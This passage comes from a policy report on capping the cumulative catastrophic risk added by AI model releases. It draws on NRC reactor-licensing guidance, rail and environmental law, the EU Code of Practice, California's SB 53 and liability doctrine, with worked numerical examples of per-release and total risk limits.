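| Less than 1 | It considers the change even if nobody has calculated the total |
| 1 to 10 | It considers the change only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below 100 |
| More than 10 | It would not normally consider the change |

A plant with a total of 60 could therefore ask for a change that adds 5, but a plant with a total of 120 could not. Even for very small additions, the NRC looks at the total if there are signs that it is considerably above 100, and then wants the operator to focus on lowering the risk. Under a stricter earlier draft, plants already above the limit could have proposed only changes that added no risk (NRC, 1997).

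The guide also guards against risk creep. The operator's estimate of the total should include the effects of earlier changes, so every change that adds risk leaves less room for the next one. An operator that has not updated its estimate has to list the missing changes and the risk each one added. When a request comes close to the limits, the NRC also wants to see the combined effect of past changes and the trend in risk. Operators may bundle changes so that one offsets another, but they should not accept more risk from likely accidents in return for less risk from unlikely ones.

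The NRC treats the limits as approximate when its own staff review a request. It is stricter with operators who approve their own changes, and does not let them count the guidelines as met if their figures exceed the limits. A rule proposed in July 2026 would also close these operators' exemption for tiny steps, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). They could make some changes without asking the NRC, but only if each change added less than 0.5 in a million and the total stayed below 100 in a million. This version is the better model for AI, because AI companies mostly approve their own releases.

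### The same rule applied to model releases

Suppose a regulator adopts a rule of this form for AI. The risk without AI is 120 in a million per year, as before, and developers plan twelve releases that would each add 4. The regulator accepts any release that adds no more than 5, as long as the total stays below 150.

| Rule | What passes | Total risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 5 per release, no limit on the total | All 12 releases | 168 |
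| Limit of 5 per release and 150 on the total | The first 7 releases | 148 |
| The same two limits, but steps below 1 are exempt from the second, and developers split each release into five | All 60 steps of 0.8 | 168 |

Under the second rule, the eighth release fails because it would take the total to 152. The third rule lets developers move at the same pace in smaller steps, as Krueger feared, so an exemption for tiny steps is safe only if somebody adds up the exempt ones.

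The increment from an AI model also depends on which other models are available. In the original example, the newest model adds 2 if the older ones are available and 28 if it is the only one. A regulator that had refused all the older models would therefore have to count 28 for the newest, and would refuse it too. But once the regulator has accepted one model, rivals of similar ability add little and pass easily, so the limit mainly restricts the developer that is ahead.

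The regulator also has to decide whether to limit the total risk or only AI's cumulative contribution to it. If cheaper biotechnology raises the risk without AI from 120 to 135, a limit of 150 on the total risk allows AI to add 15 instead of 30. Developers would object that another industry's progress had reduced their allowance. A separate limit of 30 on AI's contribution would avoid this, but the total could then reach 165. Limiting the total risk protects the public better, and the regulator can also publish AI's contribution to show how much of the total comes from AI and how much from other sources.

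### Rail safety and environmental law

The European rail principle described earlier, that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing one, allows no increase in risk. However, it does not require the existing risk to be acceptable. If a regulator adopted it for AI when the total stood at 150, the 30 that AI had already added would become part of the standard. The principle would also fail whenever the regulator's tests missed a small increase, whereas the nuclear rule requires the total to be estimated again.

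US environmental regulations from 1978 used to require federal agencies to study a project's effects together with those of other past, present and foreseeable projects, no matter who carried them out. This included the combined effects of "individually minor but collectively significant" actions. A similar rule for AI would make a developer report its own 2 in a million together with the 30 in a million from existing models and whatever it expected from its rivals' next releases. The rule would require developers to study the total but would not limit it, just as an agency could still approve a project after finding large combined effects.

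The first Trump administration removed the requirement in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In 2025 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the regulations altogether, and the Supreme Court ruled that an agency did not have to study the effects of separate projects. The underlying statute still requires agencies to study the foreseeable effects of the project itself. Lawmakers who want developers to consider their rivals' models would therefore have to write that into an AI law explicitly.

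### The baselines in AI laws

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter uses different baselines for different duties.

A developer that follows the Code may release a model only if it finds the risks "stemming from the model" acceptable. It judges this mainly by capability levels that it defines itself, with a safety margin for errors and later improvements. These levels work like a fixed baseline because they do not change when a rival releases a better model. But the Code does not specify whether a risk stems from a model if people could get the same help elsewhere, so in the invented example, a developer could report either the 28 or the 2. The Code suggests studying the capabilities of other models on the market but does not explain how this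 should affect the result. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds it unclear whether developers may use such comparisons to justify weaker safety measures.

The Code's security commitment, which is meant to protect models against theft, has an explicit post-AI baseline. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download, so a model that only equals the best open-weight one is not exempt. It is unclear from the wording whether a model is exempt if it is weaker overall than the open model but stronger in virology. Requiring the open model to be ahead in every dangerous field would be safer, since a thief might want the stolen model for just one of them.

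Developers can also skip some duties if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. They then need not give outside evaluators free access after the release or publish summaries of their reports, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They must still explain to the EU's AI Office why the reference model is safe and why the new one is similar. This avoids repeating the same tests, but a chain of such comparisons could drift in the same way as the drug trials described earlier. A regulator can prevent most of the drift by accepting only reference models that have had a full assessment.

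The AI Act may also contain a moving baseline. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, the experts who led the chapter's drafting explain that the Act's definition of systemic risk centres on capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and want the Commission to enforce it only for risks specific to the frontier. This would spare smaller developers a lot of work. But a model that has fallen behind the frontier can still help an attacker as much as it could when it was released, so the rules could stop applying to it while its contribution to the total remained.

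California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk by whether a model would "materially contribute" to a disaster. Anterola and colleagues put the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage. A model can contribute to a disaster without being necessary for it, so the most natural reading is that a developer cannot excuse itself by pointing to a rival's equally helpful model, as it could under Meta's "uniquely enable" test.

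SB 53 also excludes information that people can find in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose AI model. This sets a pre-AI baseline for information, because a textbook counts as an alternative source but a rival's chatbot does not. The baseline for other kinds of help, such as working out why a particular experiment failed, is less clear.

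Neither law's definition provides a way to add up small contributions. Anthropic's proposal, which follows the definition in SB 53, covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to serious harm. Both the chance of a disaster and the model's part in it have to be material. A developer that adds 2 in a million to the chance of a disaster could argue that this is too small to count, and so could every other developer in the same position. SB 53 also counts property damage from a single incident, as Anterola and colleagues point out, so its figures cannot serve directly as a limit on the harm in a year.

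### Making several developers liable

Courts could hold developers liable for a shared harm after it has happened. Normally a claimant has to show that the harm would not have occurred without the defendant's conduct. In the earlier asbestos example, none of the five mine owners would be liable under this test, because exposure at the other four mines would still have caused the cancer. Courts in some jurisdictions drop the test when several parties contributed to a harm, so a defendant cannot avoid liability by arguing that the others would have caused it anyway.

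The example fits an attacker who planned with one model and solved laboratory problems with another. It fits less well if five interchangeable models were available and the attacker used only one, because the worker breathed in dust at every mine, while this attacker got help from only one of the five developers. Even a court that dropped the usual test might hold only that developer liable, and investigators would first have to find out which model the attacker had used. GovAI's researchers did not attempt a full legal analysis, so it is uncertain how courts would treat such cases.

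No AI company could pay for an epidemic that killed millions of people, so liability can cover only part of the harm. Liability could still discourage a developer from relaxing its safeguards just because a rival has done so. Anthropic recommends preserving this deterrent and argues that complying with a federal safety law should not protect a company from claims under state law.

### What a limit cannot do

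To enforce a limit on total risk, a regulator needs an estimate of that total. Reactor operators base their estimates on data such as equipment failure rates, and engineers have reviewed such estimates for decades. For biological catastrophes caused just by lone attackers, Righetti's 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% a year. If the limit for such attacks were 0.5%, nobody could prove whether the risk was above or below it, so the outcome would depend on who had the burden of proof. The NRC puts that burden on the operator. An AI regulator that did the same would block every release that added more than a very small amount of risk. If the regulator had to prove that the total was too high, it could never enforce the limit.

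The NRC uses core damage as a stand-in for deaths from cancer, because estimating the deaths would take a longer and less certain analysis. An AI regulator could likewise limit something it can measure, such as the share of novices who complete a set of laboratory tasks with the best models they can get. In the trial with 153 novices, 5.2% of those with AI completed the three core tasks. The regulator could repeat the trial every year and set the limit at 20%, for example. Such a trial measures the combined help of all the models that participants can use, whoever made them. It would miss the help that trained biologists get, which would need a separate test.

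The European Commission lists withdrawal and recall among the responses to an unacceptable risk, but these work only for closed models. The risk added by an open-weight model counts toward the limit permanently, so open-weight models need a larger safety margin before release.

Foreign developers can also push the total over the limit without breaking any law that applies to them. Suppose domestic models have brought the risk to 148, and a foreign open-weight model then adds 10. If the regulator refuses a domestic model that would add 2, the total is 158 instead of 160, which is still over the limit.

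In that situation, a government could do much more by making attacks harder to carry out. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA can stop an attacker regardless of which model, if any, gave the advice. If screening prevented a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, it would lower the total in the original example from 152 to about 122 and AI's contribution from 32 to about 26, whereas withholding the newest model would lower the total by only 2. Withholding a model would make more sense if the model added 15 or 20 to the total, or if the screening were easy to get around.

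If the limit stayed at 150, however, screening would also let developers release new models that add another 28 in a million, which would cancel the whole improvement. A regulator can prevent this by lowering the limit as defences improve.

Anthropic also calls for defences that work "wherever the capability originates", such as disease surveillance and stockpiles. It says these take years to build and nobody can create them during a crisis. If twelve releases a year each added 4 in a million, a government that waited until the total reached 135 in a million would have less than four months to build them before the total passed 150.
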